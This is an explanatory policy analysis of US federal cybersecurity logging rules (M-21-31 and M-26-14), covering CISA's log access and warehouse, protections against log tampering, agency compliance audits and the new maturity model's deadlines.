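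The component's log manager, which collects the bureau's logs in one place, then receives the record. The record could stop there at EL1, because the department's top SOC did not have to be able to see it until EL2.

| Tier | Logs the component had to hold or supply | Logs the top SOC had to be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| EL1 | Level 0 | None |
| EL2 | Levels 0, 1 and 2 | Levels 0 and 1 |
| EL3 | All four levels | All four levels |

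Opening a file on a Windows machine was a level 0 event, so a department that met each deadline on its last day would have given its top SOC access to records of file openings on 27 February 2023. That was almost a year after the program opened the claims file.

That was a long time to wait for central access, which Biden's order had specifically requested. Suppose an intruder logs in to one bureau on Monday and another on Wednesday from the same outside address. Each bureau sees a single odd login and may reasonably ignore it, but a team that can see both has good reason to investigate. Young required each agency's top SOC to set up this kind of analysis across components at EL2. Few agencies had reached that tier by August 2023, although some of the others may have had central access anyway.

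### What CISA and the FBI could request

M-21-31 let CISA and the FBI request logs without first pointing to an incident. The agency holding the logs had a say in their format and how they were delivered, but the investigators set the deadline. They could demand access in near real time, so a request could amount to a live feed.

The duty applied only as far as other laws allowed. This limit matters because logs can reveal a lot about people outside government. CISA's *National Cybersecurity Protection System Cloud Interface Reference Architecture* (2021) gives the example of a telemedicine service, whose network records may reveal patients' internet addresses or even login names.

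Congress had removed most of the legal obstacles for CISA in January 2021. A provision in Title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the head of an agency disclose information to the Secretary of Homeland Security for cybersecurity purposes, even where another law would forbid it. The provision uses the word "may", so disclosure was optional until the memorandum required it.

The provision does not mention the FBI, which is part of the Department of Justice. If a privacy law restricted a log, an agency could give it to CISA but might need a separate legal basis to give it to the FBI. The Secretary may disclose information received this way, so the FBI could perhaps get some of it through CISA. The provision exempts the same national security, defense and intelligence systems as M-21-31 did.

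Vought narrowed the right of access in 2026. Agencies now have to hand over logs only after a known or suspected compromise of "one or more Federal networks", and must meet the investigators' timetable as far as practicable. Where the law restricts access to data, CISA and the FBI must follow the required procedures or work out a lawful arrangement with the agency. This seems more deferential than the statute requires of CISA.

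The narrower right would probably have been enough in December 2020, when the government knew of a compromise. It would have been less useful that summer, when nobody suspected a compromise but a search across agencies might have found it. But the wording seems to let a suspected break-in at one agency justify requests to others. CISA also has a separate statutory power to hunt for threats on civilian agencies' systems without telling them first.

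### CISA's warehouse for cloud logs

Agencies send some logs to CISA automatically, without a request. CISA has long monitored civilian agencies' internet traffic with sensors at their network gateways, through a program called EINSTEIN. As agencies moved to cloud services, some of their traffic stopped passing through those gateways, so CISA began building the Cloud Log Aggregation Warehouse (CLAW), which was still in development when Biden signed the order.

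Agencies still own the logs they send to CLAW and share only a copy, under a signed agreement with CISA. An agency can push copies to CISA's storage or let CISA's software pull them, according to AWS's *How to transfer data to the CISA Comprehensive Log Aggregation Warehouse (CLAW)*. Pushing gives the agency more control over what it shares but also more to run.

CISA asked agencies that process their logs before sharing them to deliver them within 30 minutes of getting them from the cloud provider. Providers typically took up to 15 minutes to supply the logs, so a record could reach CISA 45 minutes after the event. CISA also cited industry research showing that Russian attackers took less than 20 minutes on average to start moving from the first machine they broke into to others, while most other groups took more than two hours. CLAW could therefore help against most attackers while they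 were still on the first machine, but a Russian intruder could easily have moved on by the time the logs arrived.

CLAW is also limited by the data agencies send it, which AWS tells them will generally be network flow logs. If the claims file had been in Amazon's cloud, CISA could probably have used those logs to see that two machines had connected and how much data had passed between them, but not which file the backup program had opened. It would have had to ask the agency for that record. The file was on the bureau's own server, so CLAW would have had no data about it.

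CISA has since tried to bring more data together. Federal News Network (2023) reported that CISA had requested $424.9 million for 2024 for a new system to let its analysts combine data from different sources, as part of a restructuring of EINSTEIN. In December 2025, the software company Elastic announced that it would build a shared SIEM service for civilian agencies, in a deal worth up to $130 million. Elastic says CISA has now launched the service. If enough agencies use it, their records should be easier to compare, because they will arrive in a standard format.

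### Protecting logs from tampering

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the logs they receive. Young set out a long list of integrity duties at EL1, and each of the main ones addresses a different way logs can fail.

| Duty | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Allow only people who need logs for their job to view or change them | An employee or intruder reads logs to plan an attack, or edits them |
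| Record who views logs, and review those records | Someone with permission looks up private data, or checks whether investigators have noticed a theft |
| Promptly back up current logs, for example to write-once media | An intruder wipes the original machine |
| Check closed log files against their hashes | Someone quietly edits an old record |
| Send an alert when logging stops unexpectedly | An intruder turns off logging before doing anything else |

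Restricting who can view logs matters because attackers can use them too. Logs show which accounts have broad access and when administrators usually work, and a log of commands may include a password that someone typed on the command line.

Write-once media store data that cannot later be changed. Log backups on such media survive even if an intruder gains full control of the server, provided that the server sent its records before the intruder altered or deleted them.

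Changing even one character of a log file will almost certainly change its hash, or fingerprint. Agencies had to check each log against its stored hash periodically, and whenever anyone opened the log, for as long as they kept it. A mismatch shows that a file has changed but not how, so investigators still need a backup to recover the original.

Hashes are also hard to use on a log that is still growing, because every new record changes the hash. If the bureau's server closed its log file at midnight, the 10:42 p.m. record would have gone 78 minutes without this protection. Young relied on access controls and prompt backups to protect records during that period.

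An alarm for stopped logging works well when a busy server suddenly stops producing logs, but less well when only some records are missing. CISA warned that events can happen faster than a cloud provider can log them, and that this is more likely with reads of stored files than with changes to settings. The alarm does not go off in that case because other records keep arriving, so an investigator who finds no record of a file being read cannot be certain that nobody read it.

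An intruder could deliberately achieve the same result by setting the server to stop logging a single account. Young partly addressed this by also requiring agencies to detect unauthorized changes to their logging settings.

### When one administrator controls everything

These protections are much weaker against the people who run the logging system. Suppose an administrator uses the backup program's account to steal the claims file, then edits the log to show that the program opened a harmless file instead. The log's hash no longer matches the stored one, but an administrator who also controls the stored hashes can easily replace it. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

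| What the administrator has done | Hash of the log now | Hash used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| Edited the log | b24d | 7c1e | Mismatch |
| Edited the log and replaced the stored hash | b24d | b24d | Match |
| The same, but another team kept its own copy of the hash | b24d | 7c1e | Mismatch |

In the third row, the check passes even though the log is false, because anyone can compute a correct hash for a false record. A digital signature on the hash would help only if the administrator could not use the signing key.

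The best remedy is to keep a copy of both the log and its hash where the administrator cannot change them. Another team or an outside body such as CISA could hold the copy. Young did not clearly require this, since a central log server counted as an acceptable backup and the same administrator might run it. A department could therefore have met every integrity requirement on the list and still been unable to detect this kind of tampering. A frontier developer could have the same problem if the engineers who manage its model weight storage also manage the access logs.

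Even a copy of the logs stored elsewhere contains only what the server sent. An administrator who controls the server can stop it from creating a record or make it create a false one. Investigators would then need evidence from a system that someone else runs, such as a network equipment record of a large transfer from the storage server at 10:42 p.m.

M-26-14 is less specific about log integrity. Vought introduced regular hashing at the third of four levels in a new maturity model, and agencies have until July 2027 to reach that level. The fourth level, which has no deadline, adds temporary access permissions and "two-gate approvals" for retiring old logs. These approvals presumably require two people to agree before anyone deletes a log, which would make it harder for a single administrator to destroy evidence.

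### One central store or many connected ones

An agency can give its top SOC access to logs by copying them all into one store, or by leaving them with the components and letting the SOC search them there. M-21-31 favored the first approach by requiring agencies to forward their logs to centralized systems. M-26-14 allows the second, as long as the top SOC can readily use the logs.

CISA compares central and federated log storage in the Logging Reference Architecture (LRA), its August 2026 guide to meeting M-26-14. In a federated system, logs stay in several places under common rules. CISA considers a well-governed federated system better than a central store that "strips away context, introduces major delay, or creates a fragile chokepoint" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

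The claims file shows how each of these could go wrong. If the central store dropped the session number while converting the record, an analyst could see that the backup program had opened the file but would struggle to find what else it had done in that session. If the bureau sent its logs in hourly batches, an intruder could have moved through several machines before the record arrived. If the store itself failed, the top SOC would be unable to monitor any of the bureaus. An intruder who took control of the store could do even more harm by altering or deleting the whole department's records.

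A department can search logs scattered across its bureaus only if every bureau's system is running, grants the right permissions and uses compatible field names. If 12 bureaus' systems were each available 99 percent of the time, and failed independently, all 12 would be available at once only about 89 percent of the time. Each failure would hide just one bureau's logs, but the intruder might have been in that bureau. Each bureau's administrators can also still access its logs, so tampering remains a problem unless someone else keeps a copy.

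CISA chose to store CLAW's logs at several sites, close to where the agencies' cloud systems run, and to keep each agency's data separate. CISA's analysts search all the sites from one place with a common set of tools.

Zorz reports that CISA advises agencies against making the SIEM their main log store, partly because the only lasting copy of a record might then be one that the SIEM altered during ingestion. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) adds that the LRA recommends collecting logs as close to their source as practical and designating some as immutable evidence.

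A sensible arrangement would have each bureau send its original records straight to bulk storage that its own administrators cannot change, and have the top SOC load the most useful ones into its SIEM. This would protect the evidence from a dishonest bureau administrator and keep the details investigators need. It should also be affordable, because the department would not pay to load every log into the SIEM. The bulk store would still need an administrator, so another team should hold a copy of its hashes.

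## Judging compliance and why most agencies fell short

By the final deadline in August 2023, three of the 23 large civilian agencies had reached EL3 and 17 were still at EL0. GAO published those figures that December, after an audit of almost two years. The tiers were a crude measure, so the figures are weaker evidence of near-total failure than they appear. The agencies' inspectors general later graded the same work quite differently.

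### How GAO got its figures

GAO interviewed officials at the agencies, CISA and OMB, and read agencies' documents, including their analyses of what they still lacked and their plans to fix it. It also used a questionnaire to ask how agencies had prepared to respond to incidents, and compared their preparations with CISA's standard playbook. GAO relied on information from OMB for the agencies' tiers and described no testing of their systems. M-21-31 had told agencies to grade themselves, so the tiers were probably self-assessed.

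If so, the low grades are more believable than the high ones. An agency that had passed had little reason to report that it was failing, but an agency could have overlooked some of its systems and reported EL3 before reaching it.

| Tier | Agencies in August 2023 |
|---|---|
| EL0 | 17: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, the Interior, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); NASA; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission; the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) |
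| EL1 | 3: the General Services Administration, the Social Security Administration, the US Agency for International Development |
| EL2 | None |
| EL3 | 3: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation, the Small Business Administration (SBA) |

The Department of Homeland Security was at EL0 even though it includes CISA, which was advising everyone else on how to comply.

Two of the three successful agencies had a head start. An SBA official told GAO that the agency had begun streamlining its security services before Young issued the memorandum. Agriculture had been consolidating its security operations centers to meet an OMB requirement from fiscal 2018. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited an upgraded license and close work with its SIEM provider.

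These are the officials' own explanations, but they make sense. A department with one SOC can connect its systems to one SIEM, while a department whose bureaus each run their own has to repeat much of the work. Being small may also have helped the National Science Foundation and SBA. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and OPM are also fairly small and were both at EL0, while Agriculture is very large.

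### The agency that was 98 percent finished

One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98 percent of the requirements for EL1. The agency was still rated EL0, the same as an agency that had done nothing. Officials complained that the requirements were "all or nothing", since a few systems that fell short could keep a whole agency at a lower level.

This was harder on agencies with many systems. The Department of Education had 184 in its inventory, according to Department of Education OIG's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (2025). (An OIG is an office of inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.) At OPM, which handles human resources for the government, auditors examined 55 systems that should have met EL1, according to OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025). Suppose that each system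 had a 98 percent chance of meeting EL1, and that systems passed or failed independently. The chance that every system would pass is then:

```
55 systems:    0.98^55   = 0.33, or about 1 in 3
184 systems:   0.98^184  = 0.02, or about 1 in 40
```

If systems passed or failed independently, an agency with 184 of them would need each one to have a 99.6 percent chance of passing for the agency to have an even chance of reaching EL1. The real odds were probably better, because one team often sets up logging for many systems, so those systems tend to pass or fail together. That may be another reason consolidation helped Agriculture.

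The same audit shows how much the results depended on the scoring. OMB had also told agencies to install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors individual computers for attacks, on at least 80 percent of their equipment. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies reported having done so. GAO used a five-step scale for the incident response playbook and found that all 23 agencies had "substantially completed" the preparations. None had completed every one, so all 23 would have failed if GAO had graded the playbook the way Young graded logging.

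Strict scoring is defensible because an intruder needs only one unmonitored machine, and the last 2 percent of the work may involve the oldest and weakest systems. Partial credit may also lead an agency to start with the systems that are easiest to log and leave its most sensitive ones until last.

Still, the tiers measured progress poorly. OMB could not have told from them whether an agency at EL0 needed a month or a decade to catch up. An agency bound to miss the deadline also got no credit for bringing one more system up to standard. OMB would have learned more from the percentage of each agency's systems that met the requirements, with a separate percentage for its high value assets. It could have kept the strict standard for those assets, where a gap would do the most harm.

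### What agencies blamed

Agencies gave GAO several reasons for falling short, and many gave more than one.

| Difficulty with logging | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Funding or other resources | 17 |
| Storage capacity | 17 |
| Gaps in technology, or complicated existing systems | 12 |
| Staff | 8 |

Of the 23 agencies in GAO's audit, 17 were at EL0, 17 cited a lack of money and 17 cited a lack of storage. GAO does not say that these were the same 17 agencies, but at least 11 of the 23 must have cited both money and storage.

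Much of the funding trouble came from timing. Officials said the two-year schedule made it hard to get money for staff, software licenses and tools. Agencies normally send OMB their budget requests in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts. Young gave agencies until late October 2021 to estimate their needs, so many probably missed the usual date for fiscal 2023. The next regular budget year began in October 2023, five weeks after the EL3 deadline. Until then, an agency had to take money from other projects, get a late change to its budget or find a special source, as Agriculture did with the Technology Modernization Fund.

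Biden had told OMB to see that agencies had adequate resources, but OMB's help with budgeting evidently wasn't enough, since 17 agencies told GAO that money or resources were an obstacle. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to reach the tiers unless it got enough money to hire contractors, but M-21-31 lasted less than five years.

Some problems could not be solved within the two-year schedule, even with more money. An old system may be unable to produce the required records, and replacing it can take more than two years. NASA told GAO that it had trouble integrating data into its uniquely designed systems. The Department of Education lacked bandwidth as well as storage, so it would have struggled to move the extra logs even with enough space to store them.

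The Department of Health and Human Services said it wanted updated guidance on which logs CISA considered critical for responding to incidents, although CISA had given agencies its guide to prioritizing logs almost a year earlier. The department may have wanted fewer requirements rather than a better order for meeting them.

The figure for staff looks low, given that 16 of 24 agencies (including the Defense Department, which M-21-31 did not cover) told GAO they needed more people for incident response in general. Agencies still trying to buy storage may not yet have had to consider who would read the logs.

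An agency that misses a deadline has an incentive to say it needed more money, so these answers deserve some skepticism. But the official who expected his agency's daily log volume to grow tenfold was describing a real expense, and agencies probably could not have covered costs like that without new funding.

### The record up to 2026

GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. It left out the US Agency for International Development, whose inspector general had already made the same recommendation. Sixteen of the 19 agreed and three took no position. Among the agencies that set dates, EPA aimed to finish by 15 August 2024 and Labor by 30 September 2024, while Energy planned to comply "where technically feasible" by 2028.

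All 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, when Vought replaced the memorandum. For each one, GAO said the agency "had not provided sufficient evidence" to close it. The open recommendations are limited evidence of failure, because an agency had to meet every requirement before GAO would close one. An agency that had climbed from EL0 to EL2 would still have an open recommendation. GAO did not say which tier each agency had reached, and it now plans to check what agencies have done under M-26-14 instead.

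Inspectors general give a more detailed picture of some agencies. FISMA requires them to evaluate their agency's security every year or have an outside auditor do it. They score agencies from 1 to 5 on a common set of questions, and OMB considers a 4 effective. In CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the score for detecting and analyzing incidents depends partly on M-21-31's tiers. An agency needs EL1 for a 3, EL2 for a 4, and "demonstrated progress" toward EL3 for a 5. EL3 was due in 2023, so an agency could earn a 5 on this question in 2025 without having reached it.

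The three agencies below were all at EL0 in August 2023. Their overall incident response score also includes a second question, about how they handle incidents once they find them.

| Agency | Logging in fiscal 2025 | Detection and analysis score | Overall incident response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 19 of 55 systems below EL1 | 2 | 3 |
| Education | EL1, EL2 and EL3 requirements not met | 3 | 4 |
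| EPA | At least EL2, if the auditors applied the scale strictly | 4 | 4 |

OPM had hoped for a 5 on detection and analysis, and it rejected the finding. It said it was following a phased plan consistent with CISA's guidance. It was already collecting logs from its high value assets and financial systems, and expected to add the rest by the end of fiscal 2026. OPM also objected to being "penalized twice", because the auditors had made one recommendation about sending logs to its SIEM and another about reaching EL1. OPM OIG replied that these were different requirements, since EL1 also covered areas such as time standards and passive DNS.

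OPM had a point about the order of work, because CISA had told agencies to start with their high value assets, and an agency that did so could stay at EL0 for years. But the EL1 deadline had passed in August 2022, more than three years before the auditors published their report. Vought rescinded M-21-31 about four months before OPM was due to finish.

Education's auditors were more generous than OPM's. They gave the department a 3 on detection even though it had not met the EL1 requirements, which are necessary for that score. OPM got a 2 for a similar gap. A 2 would not have changed Education's effective rating for incident response, because it would have averaged 3.5 with the department's 5 for handling incidents, and 3.5 is enough for a 4 overall, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). The auditors also judged Education's overall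 security program to be effective.

EPA may have made the most progress of the three. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gave it a 4 for detection and analysis, which should mean it went from EL0 to at least EL2 in about two years. However, the audit explained the score in a single sentence that did not mention logging, and after Education's result, it would be unwise to assume the auditors checked the tier.

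Agencies with poor logging had scored well on incident response before. Nine of the 17 agencies at EL0 in August 2023 had received a 4 or 5 for incident response in fiscal 2022, according to ratings GAO collected, and the Department of Justice had received a 5. These scores may well have reflected good teams and sensible procedures, but nobody could tell from them whether an agency kept the records M-21-31 required.

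### What a high rating proves

SBA is a good test of whether reaching a high tier meant good security overall, because it was one of the three agencies that reached EL3 on time. In fiscal 2025, it scored a 5 for incident response but fell below the effective level in the other nine security areas, with a 3 in three of them and a 2 in six. FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA's information security program* describes the program as "largely ineffective".

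These results are compatible because logs can help an agency notice and investigate a break-in but do not fix the weaknesses that let intruders in. SBA's auditors found unresolved vulnerabilities and noncompliant settings in four of the seven systems they examined, one of which was a high value asset.

Some of SBA's other weaknesses could make its logs less useful. The agency did not consistently maintain its hardware and software inventories, and without a complete list of systems it can't confirm that every system is sending logs. It also failed to review users' access every year as its own rules required, and in one case gave someone administrator-level access before receiving a valid request. A log can show that an administrator opened a sensitive file, but to decide whether that was a problem, an analyst needs to know whether the person should have been an administrator. A frontier developer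 with a perfect record of access to its model weights would have the same difficulty if it had no reliable list of who was allowed to use them.

These problems show that an agency can have a high logging tier without being well protected. They do not show that SBA's grade was wrong in 2023, because the auditors found them about two years after it reached EL3. SBA OIG's *Evaluation of Fiscal Year 2024 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), also published after SBA reached EL3, still recommended improvements in how the agency managed incident response.

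EPA's audit shows a different problem, which is that auditors do not always base a score on tests of the control. After notifying EPA, the auditors tried to send fictitious personal information to an email address outside the government. The agency's software failed to block it in three of four tests. The auditors still gave EPA a 4 for preventing data from leaving its network, because it had received a 4 the year before and its processes had not changed much. They reported the failed tests separately and recommended fixes.

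An auditor could test logging just as directly. Someone would open a marked file on a randomly chosen server, and the auditor would ask the agency's top SOC which account had opened it, from which machine and when. A correct answer would mean that the server had recorded the event, the SOC could get the record and an analyst knew how to find it. The auditor could ask the same question about a file opened in the previous year's test, to check that the agency had kept the record.

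## Meeting the federal rule in force since May 2026

When OMB director Vought replaced M-21-31 with M-26-14, he dropped the table of 58 log types and the single grade for each agency. Agencies must now show what they can do with their logs, and they report their progress system by system. This fixes some of the old rule's worst problems, but the new memorandum contradicts itself on how long agencies must keep logs searchable, and the changeover came at a bad time for CISA.

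### Two purposes and eleven activities

M-26-14 calls the two purposes of logging "continuous event monitoring," which is the live watching a SOC usually does, and "threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics," which is reconstructing an attack after a known or suspected compromise.

Both purposes apply to every system an agency runs or someone else runs for it. These include Internet of Things devices, such as networked cameras, and operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as a building's ventilation. Palo Alto Networks' *Shifting from Data Hoarding to Active Defense* calls this perhaps the most significant structural change in the memorandum.

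The agency's logs must support eleven activities. The right-hand column below applies each one to the earlier example of a backup program opening a file of benefit claims.

| Activity | Question about the claims file |
|---|---|
| Identify who performed an operation | Which account opened the file? |
| Identify network addresses and session details | Which machine did the request come from? |
| Identify items accessed, modified or destroyed | What else did the account open or delete? |
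| Identify changes to privileges | Did someone widen the account's access first? |
| Identify changes to equipment | Had a new machine joined the network? |
| Monitor warnings from security tools | Did the antivirus software react? |
| Look for known signs of compromise | Did the machine contact a known attacker's server? |
| Look for unusual behavior | Does the program normally read this file at this hour? |
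| Work out how much data an incident affected, and what kind | How many claims left the server? |
| Work out how an attack began and spread | How did the intruder reach the storage server? |
| Generate automated alerts for all of the above | Did an alert reach an analyst? |

The current rule improves on M-21-31 in how it handles quantity. An agency could not determine quantity from the fields M-21-31 required, and it now needs some way to do so.

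The drawback is that nobody can check compliance by comparing an agency's logs with a list. For example, M-26-14 does not mention DNS logs. An agency might decide that its firewall's record of IP addresses was enough to find attackers' servers, and discover its mistake only when it needed to search its logs for a domain name, as agencies had to after SolarWinds.

Splunk, which sells SIEM software, reads the new rule as letting agencies drop low-value logs if they can prove they still meet both objectives. It is unclear who would judge the proof. Agencies must send OMB and CISA a logging plan, but M-26-14 does not require either office to approve it.

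CISA's 2022 guide, as Nextgov reported, had also told agencies to prioritize by risk, but this affected only the order of work, and every log on Young's list was still required eventually.

### The maturity model

Vought grades each information system on five elements, from Level 0 (ineffective) to Level 4 (optimal). A system that misses the Level 1 threshold for an element is graded Level 0 on that element. An "asset" in the table is a piece of hardware or software.

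| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility: share of assets in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, with daily updates | 90%, with daily updates | 95%, with daily updates |
| Collection coverage: share of inventoried assets with the logs the agency's plan requires | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Collection operations: share of baseline requirements with useful alerts | Under 50% | 50–70%, with periodic tuning | At least 70%, with routine tuning | At least 95%, with tuning by methods such as machine learning |
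| Data retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Log management | Agency stores logs | Agency encrypts stored logs | Agency also encrypts logs in transit and regularly hashes them | Agency also grants temporary access, reviews permissions and needs two approvals to retire logs |

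The percentages for coverage are less demanding than they look, because an agency measures coverage only among the assets in its inventory. The smallest share of all assets that could be sending the required logs at each level is:

```
Level 1:  0.70 x 0.50 = 0.35
Level 2:  0.80 x 0.80 = 0.64
Level 3:  0.90 x 0.90 = 0.81
Level 4:  0.95 x 0.95 = 0.90
```

A system could therefore reach Level 3 with almost a fifth of its assets sending no logs. Some tolerance is sensible, because under M-21-31 a few difficult machines could make a whole department fall short. But machines missing from an inventory are often ones everyone has forgotten, and an intruder may find them before the department does.

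An agency also can't calculate what share of its assets its inventory contains without an estimate of how many are missing. It could compare the inventory with a scan of its network, though the scan may miss machines too. SBA, which did not consistently maintain its inventories in fiscal 2025, would have struggled to produce a reliable figure.

The Level 1 threshold for alerts looks like a drafting error. "Under 50%" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a single useful alert might be enough to meet it.

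### Grading one system

Suppose the benefit claims system has 400 assets. M-26-14 doesn't explain how to count the "baseline requirements" for alerts, so the example gives the first ten activities equal weight and leaves out the eleventh, generating alerts.

| Element | The claims system | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility | 368 of 400 assets (92%) are in an inventory with daily updates | 3 |
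| Collection coverage | 340 of those 368 (92%) send the required logs | 3 |
| Collection operations | Alerts cover 4 of 10 activities (40%) | 1 |
| Data retention | Logs are searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12 | 4 |
| Log management | The bureau encrypts stored logs but not logs in transit | 2 |

The overall grade is Level 1 because a system's lowest element sets its grade. The bureau could reach Level 2 by adding alerts for one more activity and tuning them periodically. Level 3 would require alerts for seven activities, routine tuning, encryption in transit and regular hashing.

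The lowest-element rule stops an agency from making up for a serious weakness with good scores elsewhere, but the overall grade reveals little about what the weakness is. This system would be quite good for investigating an old break-in but poor at catching a new one. A system with excellent alerts that deleted its logs after six months would also be at Level 1. OMB would need the five separate scores to tell the two systems apart, but under M-26-14, agencies report only the percentage of systems at each level.

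### Reporting a whole agency

An invented agency with 50 systems might report the following:

| Level | Systems | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 13 | 26% |
| 3 | 28 | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

Under M-21-31's single grade, this agency would be at the bottom. The percentages show that 60 percent of its systems are already at Level 3 or above, and fixing even one more system would improve the percentages.

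However, the percentages give every system equal weight. The two systems at Level 0 could hold the agency's most sensitive data, and M-26-14 does not require a separate figure for high value assets. The results also depend on how an agency divides its systems. If it split a well-run system into three, its percentages would improve without any change to its logs.

The deadlines still seem to make no allowance for a few systems that fall short. Agencies have to achieve at least a given level "across all elements of the maturity model". On a strict reading, the agency in the example would miss even the Level 1 deadline because of its two systems at Level 0, though OMB could still see how narrowly it had missed.

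### Six months or three

M-26-14's baseline requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts and detection software can use searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first need preparation, such as moving them out of an archive.

The maturity model has a lower standard. At Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, logs need to be searchable for only three months. The six-month requirement appears at Level 4, which agencies never have to reach. Barmettler, whose company sells assessments of agencies' readiness for the rule, advises them to design for the baseline, because an agency could report Level 3 on time and still violate the memorandum.

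That is the safest reading, but the baseline has no deadline of its own, and agencies only had to provide for it in their plans. A security chief with a tight budget may well aim instead for the standard OMB will grade agencies on.

For example, the six-month rule would have kept the record of the Ortiz login of 14 June 2020 searchable until 14 December, the day after CISA's shutdown order. Under the Level 3 rule, the record would have gone into an archive in mid-September, and investigators would have had to restore it before searching it.

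Meeting the longer requirement should not cost much. At the storage prices used earlier, an agency collecting 7 terabytes a day would pay about $120,000 a year to keep three more months of logs in active storage instead of cold storage, provided its tools could search the logs in active storage.

The alert requirements are mismatched in a similar way. The baseline requires alerts for all the other activities, while Level 3 requires them for only 70 percent of the baseline.

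### The deadlines

CISA published the LRA on 20 August 2026, the last day Vought had allowed. The agencies' deadlines run from that date.

| Deadline | Days after the LRA | What agencies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | 90 | Submit a logging plan |
| 18 December 2026 | 120 | Reach Level 1 |
| 16 February 2027 | 180 | Reach Level 2 |
| 6 July 2027 | 320 | Reach Level 3 |

CISA gave agencies a template for the plans, according to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026). Agencies file the plans through CyberScope, the government's online system for security reports. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public count of how many agencies filed on time.

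Agencies have only 30 days between the plan and Level 1, too little time to buy and install much equipment. Young had given them a year to reach EL1. But Level 1 is far easier than EL1, and some of the 19 OPM systems that fell short of EL1 in fiscal 2025 may already meet it.

An agency cannot literally meet the retention thresholds with a new log. Level 1 calls for six months of retention and Level 3 for 12 months, but a log first turned on when the LRA came out will be 120 days old at the Level 1 deadline and 320 days old at the Level 3 deadline. OMB will presumably accept proof that the agency has set its systems to keep the log long enough. Otherwise, adding a useful new log could lower a system's grade.

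CISA must also re-evaluate the LRA at least once a year. Whenever it publishes an update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. If these deadlines are taken literally, an update announced on 15 January 2027 would bring the Level 3 deadline forward from 6 July to 15 May.

### What CISA's guide asks for

CISA's main point in the LRA is that collecting a log doesn't make it usable. Zorz explains that a fully connected source can still fail investigators because its records arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps. Some systems also reduce their records to summaries that contain too little information for an investigation.

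CISA therefore tells agencies to decide first what they need to be able to do when attacked, then work out what data, storage and protection this requires. For threat hunting, analysts should be able to follow the same account or machine through logs from different systems. For forensics, investigators should be able to reconstruct the full sequence of events from records reliable enough to serve as evidence.

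Agencies should also compare their monitoring with a catalogue of attackers' known methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, and state in their plans how quickly logs must arrive. An auditor can then hold each agency to the time limit it set, which was not possible under M-21-31's vaguer wording.

Besides searchable and retrievable logs, the LRA has a category for immutable data, which nobody can alter once it is stored. An agency might keep the claims server's file access records searchable for six months, archive them for another six, and store an immutable copy elsewhere from the start to protect against a dishonest administrator. The LRA goes further here than M-26-14's maturity model, which requires regular hashing but not immutable copies.

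It is hard to say how binding the LRA is. Vought wrote that agencies "must adhere" to it, but Barmettler describes it as a decision-making framework that doesn't mandate a set of products. An agency could follow it by deciding, with reasons, that few of its logs need immutable storage.

CISA also sets limits on AI-generated findings. If an AI tool reports that someone has stolen the backup program's credentials, the agency should treat that finding as derived data, keep the server's original records unchanged and preserve the link between the two. It should also save enough information about how the tool produced the finding for an analyst to reproduce or challenge it, for example by identifying a timestamp the tool misread.

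People should still review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. Review could slow the response to a fast attack, and Vought justified M-26-14 partly on the grounds that attackers use AI to move faster. Locking one program's account for an hour would probably not need a person's approval, but disconnecting a benefits system might. Agencies would benefit from deciding in advance which actions need approval.

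Under the LRA, agencies that run AI systems themselves are to log prompts, outputs, the actions of AI agents and the model's lineage (where it came from). Barmettler's list covers how people use a model but does not include reading or copying its weights. If an agency stored weights on its own systems, the general duty to identify which items someone accessed should still cover the weights.

### The case for and against the change

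John Harmon of Elastic told CyberScoop that the memorandum "sharpens focus on real-time threat detection" and lets agencies build logging systems that suit their missions. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* presents the change as a response to agencies that could not follow the old rule without "unsustainable costs and tool sprawl". Elastic has a commercial reason to praise the change, since it sells logging software and has the contract for CISA's shared SIEM service. But agencies made much the same complaint to GAO in 2023, before the new rule existed.

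The savings could be large, and almost all of them would come from collecting less log data. The table assumes the same prices as the earlier estimates and applies M-26-14's minimum retention of six months in active storage and six in cold storage.

| Logs collected and kept | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 70 TB a day, under M-21-31's retention rule | $33.5 million |
| 70 TB a day, under M-26-14's retention rule | $29.2 million |
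| 7 TB a day, under M-26-14's retention rule | $2.9 million |

Keeping logs for the full 30 months, but moving them to cold storage after six, would have added only about 6 percent to either of the last two figures.

Agencies may already have deleted some of the older logs. In May 2026, an agency that had followed M-21-31 from the start would have held logs going back to November 2023. Vought did not tell agencies to preserve logs older than a year, although other federal records rules may require them to keep some. If investigators learn in 2027 of an intrusion that began in 2024, the agency may have deleted the evidence to save on storage.

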